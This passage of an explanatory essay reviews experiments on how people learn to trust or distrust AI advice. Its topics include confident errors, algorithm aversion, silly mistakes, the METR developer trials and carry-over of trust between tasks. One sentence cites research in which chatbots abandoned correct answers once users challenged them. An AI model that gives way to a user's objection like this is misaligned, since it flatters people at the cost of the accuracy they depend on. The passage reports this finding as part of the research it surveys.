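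The AI's record mattered more than a person's. On the final question, a helpful AI persuaded 90% and a mixed one 55%. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. They often didn't know why the answer they had to defend was right, and their poor explanations may have kept them from getting credit for being right. The AI results suggest that people are willing to judge an AI by its record when they can see it.

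On the first question, before the advisor had any record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisors. The researchers conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see it fail. A good record had no clear effect in the planned test, although one later comparison found a rise from 74% to 90%. If trust starts this high, someone who never finds out about the errors has little reason to lower it.

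The first three experiments used students at a single American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback. Participants earned nothing for being accurate, and five short conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use. The assistant was also told to argue, whereas an ordinary chatbot errs by accident and may back down when a user objects. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* cites research in which models abandoned correct answers after users challenged them, and a user who sees that happen may count a right answer as an error. The exact percentages could well differ in ordinary use. The contrast between feedback and no feedback is more reliable, because it appeared both between the first two experiments and within the third, which assigned feedback at random.

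### Can the AI's own confidence replace feedback?

A chatbot that stated its confidence could warn users about its weaker answers, if that confidence was accurate or users could tell when it wasn't. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can tell. They asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

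After ten photos without feedback, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognized it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized it as underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right. Ten photos gave them little evidence. Even someone who knew every correct answer would find it hard to tell an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time.

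The mistake still affected what they did. On 30 more photos, people with the overconfident AI adopted its advice more often than those with the well-calibrated one (70% against 57%), but their accuracy improved less, by about 7 percentage points compared with 12.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers announced at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each of the first ten photos and on the AI's overall accuracy. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly, while the rest got it wrong despite having been told the answer. Because the researchers gave both the answer and feedback, the experiment provides little evidence of what feedback alone would achieve.

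Knowing about the overconfidence didn't clearly improve the results either. People accepted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy improved by 8 points, which was not reliably more than before. People have to detect a fault to learn from it, but those who detected this one overgeneralized and distrusted the AI's predictions as well as its confidence scores, even though the predictions were as accurate as ever.

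### Misjudging AI after hours of use

People who use AI for longer, on work they know well, may form a more accurate impression of it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Most had already spent tens or hundreds of hours using language models. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI.

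Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of uncertainty from 2% to 39%. The researchers calculated this slowdown from completion times that the developers themselves had supplied.

Programming gives plenty of feedback on individual errors, because faulty code often fails to run. But the developers did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken without AI. They could notice every bug the AI introduced and still misjudge whether using it was worthwhile. The trial measured time saved, not the accuracy of answers, so it bears only indirectly on a dosage question. But it shows that experienced people can use a tool for many hours on familiar work and barely correct a mistaken belief about how much it helps.

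The slowdown itself is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with 57 developers, which began in August 2025. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

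People may still overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work, and the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. Seven respondents reported a tenfold or greater gain in the value of their work on at least two measures. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

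METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to their knowledge of the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains, though AI may also help less with their work. If the first explanation is right, reading about that gap did more to lower their estimates than daily use did for the other groups.

### Which tasks give feedback?

In some everyday tasks, users can see an AI's errors without any effort, but in others they have to look for them. Jones and colleagues note that real feedback, unlike the feedback their participants received, can come late, have several possible explanations, or never come. Feedback on high-stakes questions can have the same problems.

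| Feedback | Everyday example | High-stakes example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and clear | Code that fails to run, or a recommended restaurant that has closed | A court filing that a clerk rejects |
| Late | Advice on planting bulbs for next spring | A retirement plan that falls short decades later |
| Several possible explanations | A cake that sinks, perhaps because the oven was too cool | A fever that passes after the wrong dose |
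| None unless the user checks | A summary of a long article, or a claim about history | A flawed contract clause that nobody has yet disputed |

Even quick feedback reveals only some errors. Code can run without crashing but add up the wrong column, and a restaurant recommended as the best in town can be open but not the best. Still, a user who never checks anything will mostly notice errors in tasks from the first row. AI companies can often test these tasks automatically and train their models to do better at them. Users may therefore see fewer and fewer errors in code, while summaries and medical answers, whose errors they don't see, don't improve as much.

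Some high-stakes questions belong in the first row, but most resemble the other three. People usually ask about medicine or law because they don't know the answer, so they can't check it themselves the way the woman can with films. The outcome may not show whether the advice was right either, since most childhood fevers pass whatever a parent does, and an investment can do well for reasons unrelated to the advice. When people do get clear feedback, it may be the harm that a wrong answer caused.

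Suppose the woman's chatbot gets 15% of dosage questions wrong, but only one wrong dose in twenty causes symptoms she would trace to the dose. Unless she checks the answers against the packet or in some other way, she will notice an error in fewer than 1% of them, so a chatbot that is right 85% of the time will look more than 99% accurate to her.

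## How much does a noticed error lower trust, and do silly mistakes count for more?

Suppose the woman catches the wrong film credit. If her confidence in the chatbot rested on the equivalent of 20 checked answers, she should lower her estimate of its accuracy on everyday questions by about four percentage points and keep using it. Real people adjust less consistently. In some experiments, a brief look at a machine's record led people to give it up for something worse. In others, their opinion of the machine fell much less than its record seemed to justify. People also tend to see failure at an easy task as a particularly bad sign.

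### Giving up on the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported the classic result that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. The research tested statistical models rather than chatbots. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted real business students' class percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same application data.

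One group first made 15 predictions and learned how far off they were. A second group saw how far off the model's predictions were, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on the next ten students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's predictions would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But those who had seen the model's errors chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly put people off their own judgment. The pattern was the same when people chose between the model and another participant. It also held in a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people's error was nearly twice the model's.

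Of the people in the five studies who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that made the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

Did seeing the errors ruin their calibration? The beliefs that people reported in the largest study, with 1,036 participants, suggest the opposite.

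| Number of the 50 states ranked exactly right | Estimate by people who had seen no predictions | Estimate by people who had seen these predictions | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| By the participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

People who had seen no predictions greatly overestimated the model, and those who had seen its errors overestimated it by less than half as much. Seeing the errors made their trust more accurate but led to worse decisions, since a model that gets fewer states right than you had hoped is still worth choosing if you would get even fewer right. The loss of trust does not fully explain the drop in reliance. Even among participants who thought the model was closer to perfect than they were, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

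One possible reason is that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect the model to keep making an error that she could learn to avoid.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later narrowed the result in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People can nearly always edit a chatbot's output, so they may be more forgiving than the admissions officers, who had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once.

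Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) argued that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and described the 2015 finding as applying to people who have seen an algorithm err. Similarly, in experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed an AI more readily than a human advisor until feedback exposed its mistakes, so the evidence doesn't point to a general dislike of machines.

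Errors tend to affect trust more than successes do. In an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, people supervised a system with the help of an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its correct recommendations did. If failures were rare, this may not have been an overreaction.

### Confident mistakes and slow recovery

The admissions officers chose only once, so their choices can't show how long the loss of trust lasts. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) followed people through a 60-round betting game. In each round, a participant saw a question, an AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. The questions were about invented facts, such as which painting had turned up in a hidden vault, so nobody could know or look up the answer. The participant judged whether the AI was right,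 bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether the judgment was correct.

The researchers simulated the AI, so they controlled its mistakes. Normally it was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong, which made it a useful guide. For one group, the AI was wrong in rounds 11 to 15, each time with a stated confidence of at least 70%, and then went back to normal for the remaining 45 rounds.

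This group staked about 5 cents a round on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that never saw the confident errors. It also less often judged the AI's answers correctly (78% of the time, compared with 89%). The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows the results from the 19th round on, when all the groups were using the normal AI again.

| Confident errors | Average stake up to round 40 | Average stake after round 40 | Total winnings |
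|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single confident error lowered stakes by about half a cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Five errors lowered them by 1.4 cents, and more than 25 rounds later that group's stakes had not recovered. Errors beyond the fifth did not lower stakes further, although winnings continued to fall. One wrong film credit is closest to the second row of the table, so on this evidence it might have little effect on trust by itself, but a run of them could do lasting damage.

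The AI was also wrong in about 30% of its normal rounds, yet the control group's stakes rose as the game went on. People could tolerate errors that came with a warning, but confident errors damaged their trust. A chatbot that gets a film credit wrong usually sounds sure. Five right answers given with low stated confidence did somewhat less harm. People who had seen those later won 4.2 cents a round, compared with 4.0 cents after confident errors and 5.2 cents in the control group.

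A low bet in this game meant that participants were unsure whether they could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. It didn't necessarily mean they thought the AI was wrong, because they could also bet against it. Wins and losses were equal, so the reliance threshold was 50%, and people who judged correctly about four times in five would on average have won more by ignoring their doubt and betting the full 10 cents every time. The same doubt would be much more useful to a parent measuring out medicine.

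Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested whether the loss of trust spread to a second task. They mixed trivia with maths questions and limited the confident errors to one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the fall carried over.

The AI's confidence on the unaffected questions was as reliable as before, so people lost money by doubting it there. But they couldn't have known that, and when one system answers both kinds of question, it is reasonable to suspect that a fault with one kind also affects the other. The experiment used two clearly labelled question types, and sessions lasted under seven minutes on average. Everyday users don't get such labels, and they aren't told soon after every answer whether it was right.

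### Failing at something easy

In the betting game, nobody knew the answers, so no mistake could look sillier than another. Real mistakes do vary in how silly they look, and researchers noticed that this affects trust long before chatbots. In Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust*, people looked for targets using an automated aid. The aid missed easy-to-see targets for some people and difficult ones for others.

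People who had seen the aid err on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where people most need help, and performed worse overall. A second study found the same when the aid erred on both easy and difficult trials rather than only on difficult ones. It made little difference whether the aid missed a target or reported one that wasn't there.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer a theory of why this happens. When people judge another person, they assume that people at any level of ability do better on easy tasks than on hard ones. They therefore treat failing an easy task as strong evidence of low ability, because able people hardly ever do, and failing a hard task as weak evidence, because almost everyone does.

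The table gives invented failure rates for strong and weak students to illustrate how much difference this makes. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at the start, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the student is strong, given a single answer.

| Question | Strong students fail | Weak students fail | Chance of being strong after a failure | Chance of being strong after a success |
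|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 20% | 9% | 55% |
| Hard | 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The chance was 50% before the answer. Failing the easy question lowers it to 9%, while failing the hard one lowers it only to 40%. But getting the hard question right changes the chance more than getting the easy one right.

This is good reasoning about students. Applied to an AI, it works only if what is easy for people is also easy for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people assume this too readily, and call the habit human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person believes a task has for an AI is

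λ × (its difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (its true difficulty for the AI),

where λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 0 the person sees the AI's difficulties as they are, and at λ = 1 she simply substitutes human ones. Because AI ability is jagged, the substitution can mislead her in both directions. She will think too little of a system that fails at something easy, and too much of one that succeeds at something hard.

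### Predicting ChatGPT's maths

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict whether an AI would succeed. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test, from fourth grade to the end of high school, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so failing an easy problem was no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

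People expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, but its accuracy did not change with difficulty. Asked to predict its performance, 911 participants gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Another group's predictions for a randomly chosen person fell from about 85% to 30%. People did distinguish ChatGPT from a human, since their expectations for it fell only half as steeply.

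About 800 participants then learned whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, easy or hard, and revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. As the theory predicted, failures on easy problems lowered predictions more than failures on hard ones, and successes on hard problems raised them more than successes on easy ones. On average, 9% of people had got the problems in the easy-failure group wrong, compared with 77% in the hard-failure group. The researchers estimated that this difference made predictions fall about five percentage points more after an easy failure than after a hard one.

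The corresponding difference for successes was about 13 points. A silly mistake did count for more than an understandable one, but the difficulty of the problem mattered less for failures than for successes. One impressive success may therefore change someone's opinion of an AI more than one silly mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this is partly because people also learn directly from similar tasks. Participants had to predict performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem seemed especially relevant and a failure on an easy one less so.

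Current models would rarely fail at school maths, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The figures are still a fair test of people's reasoning, which depends on what people expect of an AI rather than on the particular model.

### Sixty rounds of delegation

People might stop projecting once they have seen enough results. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to an AI or to a randomly chosen person, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems had a blue border and were at grade-school level, and people solved 78% of them. The other half had a green border and were at high-school level, and people solved 23% of them. The AI solved 66% of each kind, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to a person and the green ones to the AI.

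For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 had a "black box", which the instructions described without referring to a person. After the 60 rounds, everyone decided whom to use for ten more problems of each colour.

| Final decision | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem (too much reliance) | 34% | 15% |
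| AI for the hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

The theory explains the extra reliance on Morgan. Someone who thinks of ability as a single scale and sees an AI beat people at high-school maths will conclude that it also beats them at grade-school maths. In the theory's extreme case, where λ is 1, a person always ends up using the AI either for everything or for nothing. A person can go on using it for nothing indefinitely, like the user in Gans's model who stops asking about medicine.

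The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in overreliance remained after the researchers controlled for this. The rise in good decisions is less certain, because it didn't appear in an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, although the fall in overreliance did. Many people in that sample seem to have misjudged which colour was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the problems by school level for the second sample.

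Chatbots come across much more like Morgan than like a black box. If that encourages users to apply human standards of easy and hard, silly mistakes will seem more damning, and clever answers more reassuring, than they should.

### A car seat and baby food

Dreyfuss and Raux's third test used Dewey, a real chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches each question to one of a stock of answers checked by people. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a sound answer to a question the parent didn't ask. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told whether to install the seat in the front or back of the car, or which brand of baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but it's much easier to imagine a person mishearing the question in the first way than in the second.

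The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like this. In each pair, users asked the same thing and got answers that other parents rated equally useless, but one misunderstanding seemed much more reasonable than the other. They then recruited 905 people who were or expected to become parents. Each participant read three exchanges in which Dewey did well and two in which it failed, and the two groups differed only in how reasonable the failures were.

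Trust fell after the failures in both groups, but it fell 75% further when the failures were unreasonable. At the end, participants could take a link either to the chatbot or to a library of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot. That was only about 15 people and six people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

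The parents who turned away may have been reacting to the less dangerous kind of error. A parent who asks about car seats won't act on advice about baby food, so that mistake only wastes a few seconds. An answer that nearly fits the question is more likely to go unnoticed. If people lose the most trust over absurd errors, they are reacting most strongly to the errors least likely to harm them.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. Most users know little about how an AI works or what it was trained on, so it's natural to guess at first that what is hard for people is also hard for the AI. A person who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately wouldn't be misled by it, but could take much longer to learn anything. The guess will also sometimes be right, since a silly mistake can be a sign of a weaker system.

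### An experiment where easy errors cost no more

If silly mistakes lower trust more than other mistakes do, people should pay less to use a tool that makes them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 American adults and an AI tool that turned written instructions into diagrams. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complex arrangements with forks. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

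Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. If someone who cares only about the average payoff bids $0.25, they think the tool has a 50% chance of success.

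| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success that would justify the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors did lower the bids, but only by about a cent and a half per error. The success rate that people saw fell by 40 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the chance of success implied by their bids fell by 12 points. Bids also reflect dislike of risk and doubts about writing good instructions. These may explain why bids were low overall, but they less easily explain why bids changed so little.

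Which diagrams the tool got wrong also made little difference. People who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid $0.25, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, there could still be a modest effect of about three cents, roughly as much as two additional errors lowered bids. But if easy failures hurt trust as much as the theory suggests, a sample of this size should have shown a clear difference.

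### What could reconcile the results

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care about both alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected, and clarity is how sure the user is of what those strengths and weaknesses are. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people don't find that unsettling because they know what a calculator can do.

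The diagram tool oddly struggled with simple diagrams, but participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, so the failures were grouped at one end and anyone paying attention could work out the pattern. The parents saw Dewey answer three questions well and then misunderstand two in ways they could not have predicted. When people can't see a pattern that shows where errors are likely, they may wonder what else could go wrong.

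The average bid may also have hidden an effect if people learned which kinds of diagram the tool got wrong. The diagrams they bid on ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams could reasonably bid less for those and more for the rest, and end up with the same average as someone who had seen it fail on complex ones and did the opposite. The equal averages would then reflect trust that was well matched to the type of diagram, not indifference to silly mistakes.

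The two teams also measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux found their clearest effects in what people believed and in which of two free links they chose. People split almost evenly between the links, so a small loss of trust could shift a noticeable number of them from one to the other. Anthis and colleagues measured what people would pay. When they asked participants how useful they expected AI to be, easy errors did lower the ratings more than hard ones. The evidence for that difference is weak (one-sided *p* = 0.036), but it suggests that a silly mistake can lower someone's opinion of a tool without much changing what they will pay to use it.

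Familiarity with AI may also matter. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while those who followed the subject more closely did not. Perhaps people who already know that AI can fail at simple tasks are less surprised when it does. If so, silly mistakes will lower trust less as more people come to expect them, but people will also learn less from them.

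### Caution or contempt?

Noticing errors can teach a user caution, so that she keeps using the chatbot but checks it where a mistake would hurt, or contempt, so that she thinks less of it everywhere and ignores it even where it would have helped. Madhavan and colleagues' participants were closer to contempt, since they rejected the aid's advice on the trials that were hardest to do alone. The admissions officers who chose not to use a model they had watched outperform them were also closer to contempt.

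However, most of these experiments were unlikely to detect caution, because participants couldn't accept an answer provisionally and then check it, as the woman does when she reads the medicine packet. The admissions officers had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, the parents had to pick one link, and the bidders could only offer more or less money.

The delegation experiment came closest, because it let people trust the AI on some problems and not on others. More than half of the participants in each group correctly distinguished the problems on which to trust it. But they had 60 rounds of immediate feedback, and the problems were already sorted into two colours.

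The chatbot sounded just as sure about the film credit as it did when it was right, and that is more useful to notice than how easy the question was. But a silly mistake may draw attention to the easy question, which naturally leads people to conclude that a system that gets films wrong will get medicine wrong too. In the betting game, confident errors made people doubt whether they could tell good answers from bad ones. That doubt is a reason to check a dose, but not to dismiss the chatbot.

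The wrong conclusion might still lead the woman to do the right thing if she loses enough trust in the chatbot to read the packet. Contempt for the chatbot is harmful when it leads her to ignore a warning that the dose she has in mind is too high. The reliance threshold for that warning is only 5%, and none of the losses of trust in these experiments comes close to justifying ignoring it. If she does, she will repeat the admissions officers' mistake of giving up on a source that is worse than she had hoped without having a better one.

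## Does an error on one task change trust on other tasks?

When the chatbot names the wrong director, the woman learns something about its answers on films. She has no record of its answers on medicine, so any doubt she feels about the dose has to carry over from elsewhere. Studies of chatbots, robots, cockpit instruments and government algorithms all show some carry-over, but the amount varies widely, and people's opinions of a system don't always match how they use it.

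### One assistant, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles an ordinary chatbot session. In it, 240 American adults worked with one AI assistant on three kinds of task, in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

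Each task lasted ten rounds. In every round, participants either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one. Before each task and after each round, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher tended to start the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Experience on the first task may not have caused this difference, because some people give machines high ratings whatever happens. In the same experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. When the researchers checked whether personal traits could explain the link between tasks, they adjusted for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of hard thinking, but not for willingness to trust automation.

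The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test, because any effect of the previous task's actual accuracy must come from experience. Each additional 10 points of accuracy on the previous task raised people's initial expectations for the next one by only 0.9 points. Someone coming from the picture task, where the AI was right 90% of the time, would therefore start the next task expecting accuracy about 5 points higher than someone coming from the grammar task, where it was right 30% of the time. The true effect could be larger, because everyone had seen both other tasks by the third task, so the comparison there shows only the effect of which came last.

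Another analysis compared each person with themselves and found no clear carry-over (0.4 points for every 10). This estimate is probably too low, because someone who happens to start the second task with high expectations will tend to finish it with high expectations too, and will then seem to lower them for the third. Overall, the evidence supports some carry-over from experience, but probably less than 3 to 4 points for every 10.

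Participants also learned slowly within each task. Before starting, they said how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer was right, and if it was wrong. The researchers used these replies to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. For example, someone who gives the AI a 60% chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on four earlier answers, should drop to 48% after one wrong answer. Participants changed their beliefs about half as much as this calculation implies, so that person would drop only to 54%.

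Some of the apparent slowness may come from errors in people's guesses about how they would react to an answer they haven't seen. These errors make their later reactions look weaker than they were. The strictest analysis excluded cases where the guesses made no sense, such as expecting to trust the AI more after a mistake, which left 3,430 updates from 7,200 rounds. Looser exclusion rules gave nearly the same result.

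Belief affected reliance. A belief 10 points higher was associated with about 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. At that rate, the 5-point difference between people coming from the picture task and those coming from the grammar task would raise the share who let the AI answer from 50% to only about 52%. This rough estimate suggests that a modest carry-over in belief could leave behaviour almost unchanged.

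### Is it a mistake to carry trust over?

Biswas and colleagues regard the three tasks as unrelated, so they count any carry-over of trust from one task to the next as irrational. That is right only if accuracy on one task doesn't help predict accuracy on another, that is, if the correlation *r* is 0.

The participants had no reason to assume this. They used the same assistant throughout, and an assistant that fails at one task may be poor overall. Someone who was equally uncertain about both tasks and put *r* at 0.3 would raise her expectation for the next task by 3 points for every 10 points she raised it for the last one. This is about what the main analysis showed, and 0.3 is a sensible guess for a chatbot.

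In this experiment, however, carrying trust over made people's expectations less accurate. The three accuracies were always 30%, 60% and 90%, so an assistant that did badly on one task was bound to do better on the others. The remaining two tasks averaged 75% when the grammar task (30%) came first, and 45% when the picture task (90%) came first. Participants would have done best to expect better results after a bad first task and worse results after a good one, but they couldn't have known that. The experiment can therefore show that people carry trust over, but not that they carry over too much.

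### Most single answers change nothing elsewhere

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), found far less carry-over between tasks. It collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

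In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs produced no change. To find enough changes to study, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and then showed participants more of those pairs. The full collection therefore contains many more changes than random pairs would have produced.

People were fairly consistent about which questions they thought were related. A wrong answer in chemistry, for example, was likely to change their expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change them about arithmetic. Given one pair of questions that changed most people's minds and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A simpler model that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time, and one that also used whether both questions came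 from the same task did so 69% of the time.

Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT's estimate of the average chance that an answer would change expectations about another question was 46% for wrong answers and 32% for right ones. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs of questions, because BERT was trained on pairs chosen to change minds, but the difference between them is still informative. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colour would probably not change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. An absurd everyday mistake could therefore affect trust on harder subjects even when a long run of correct everyday answers does not.

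### Do better models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether people's expectations matched what particular models could do, and whether the match got worse as the stakes rose. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the person's belief that it will. The score for that question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

When the model is right, a person's score is her belief that it is right. When it is wrong, her score is her doubt (1 minus her belief) multiplied by *α*. A belief of 80% scores 0.8 if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, it scores 0.2 when *α* is 1 and 19.8 when *α* is 99. The researchers divided the average score by the highest score possible, so that perfect foresight would earn 1, and called the result weighted generalized accuracy.

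The weight *α* has the same role as the ratio of loss to gain, *L*/*G*, so an *α* of 1 corresponds to a reliance threshold of 50% and an *α* of 99 to a threshold of 99%. The table shows four of the eight models tested, from GPT-4, the most capable, to Alpaca, a small model.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
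| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. The researchers concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, people can become overconfident about the most capable models after seeing a few good answers. In their examples of how this can happen, Llama-2 correctly worked out an economic quantity but then failed at basic arithmetic, and it kept track of players swapping positions in one soccer problem but not in another that was almost identical.

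But the ranking at 99% is weak evidence. GPT-4 leads Alpaca by about 0.10 at the 50% threshold and trails by only 0.013 at 99%. Each score came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap as small as 0.013 could be due to chance. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would think, based on judgments about unnamed models. Nobody in the study used GPT-4 and then decided whether to trust it with something important.

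The measure also barely reflects how many answers are wrong. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the weight falls on wrong answers, and dividing by the highest possible score removes most of the information about how many there are. The score is therefore roughly how much people doubt wrong answers on average. Suppose a weak model is wrong half the time and a strong one a fifth of the time, and people give the weak model's wrong answers a 61% chance of being right and the strong model's 62%. The strong model scores slightly worse, but across 100 questions, people's misplaced confidence in it would be equivalent to fully believing about 12 wrong answers, compared with about 30 for the weak model.

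A user who needed to be 99% sure before acting would not act on a belief of 62%. The danger would come from the smaller number of answers that people were nearly certain about, which an average may not show. The results therefore support only the conclusion that a more capable model's failures aren't automatically easier to foresee. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its scores don't show how well people can judge the models of late 2026.

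### One answer or a general impression

Most answers in Vafa and colleagues' study didn't change people's estimates on other tasks, while participants in Biswas and colleagues' study carried over their opinion of an assistant. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of evidence, since the first group saw one answer and the second saw ten, each with feedback. If one wrong answer lowers someone's estimate by 6 points on the same task, and 30% of that carries over, her estimate on another task falls by less than 2 points. Many people who answer in round numbers would report no change.

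The two studies also differed in what they asked. Vafa and colleagues asked about a particular question, which participants could read and judge for difficulty. Biswas and colleagues asked how well the assistant would do on the first item of a new kind of task, so participants had less to go on besides their general impression of the assistant. After adjusting for the previous task, participants expected about the same performance at the start of all three tasks, although the AI's actual accuracy on them ranged from 30% to 90%.

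The woman asking about her son's medicine can see that a dose is a serious and specific thing to ask about, but she can't judge how hard the question is for a chatbot, so she may rely on her general impression of it. One wrong film credit would barely affect that impression. A run of confident errors might affect it more, as in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, where more than half of the fall in bets carried over between trivia and maths.

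### Trust spreads between similar tasks

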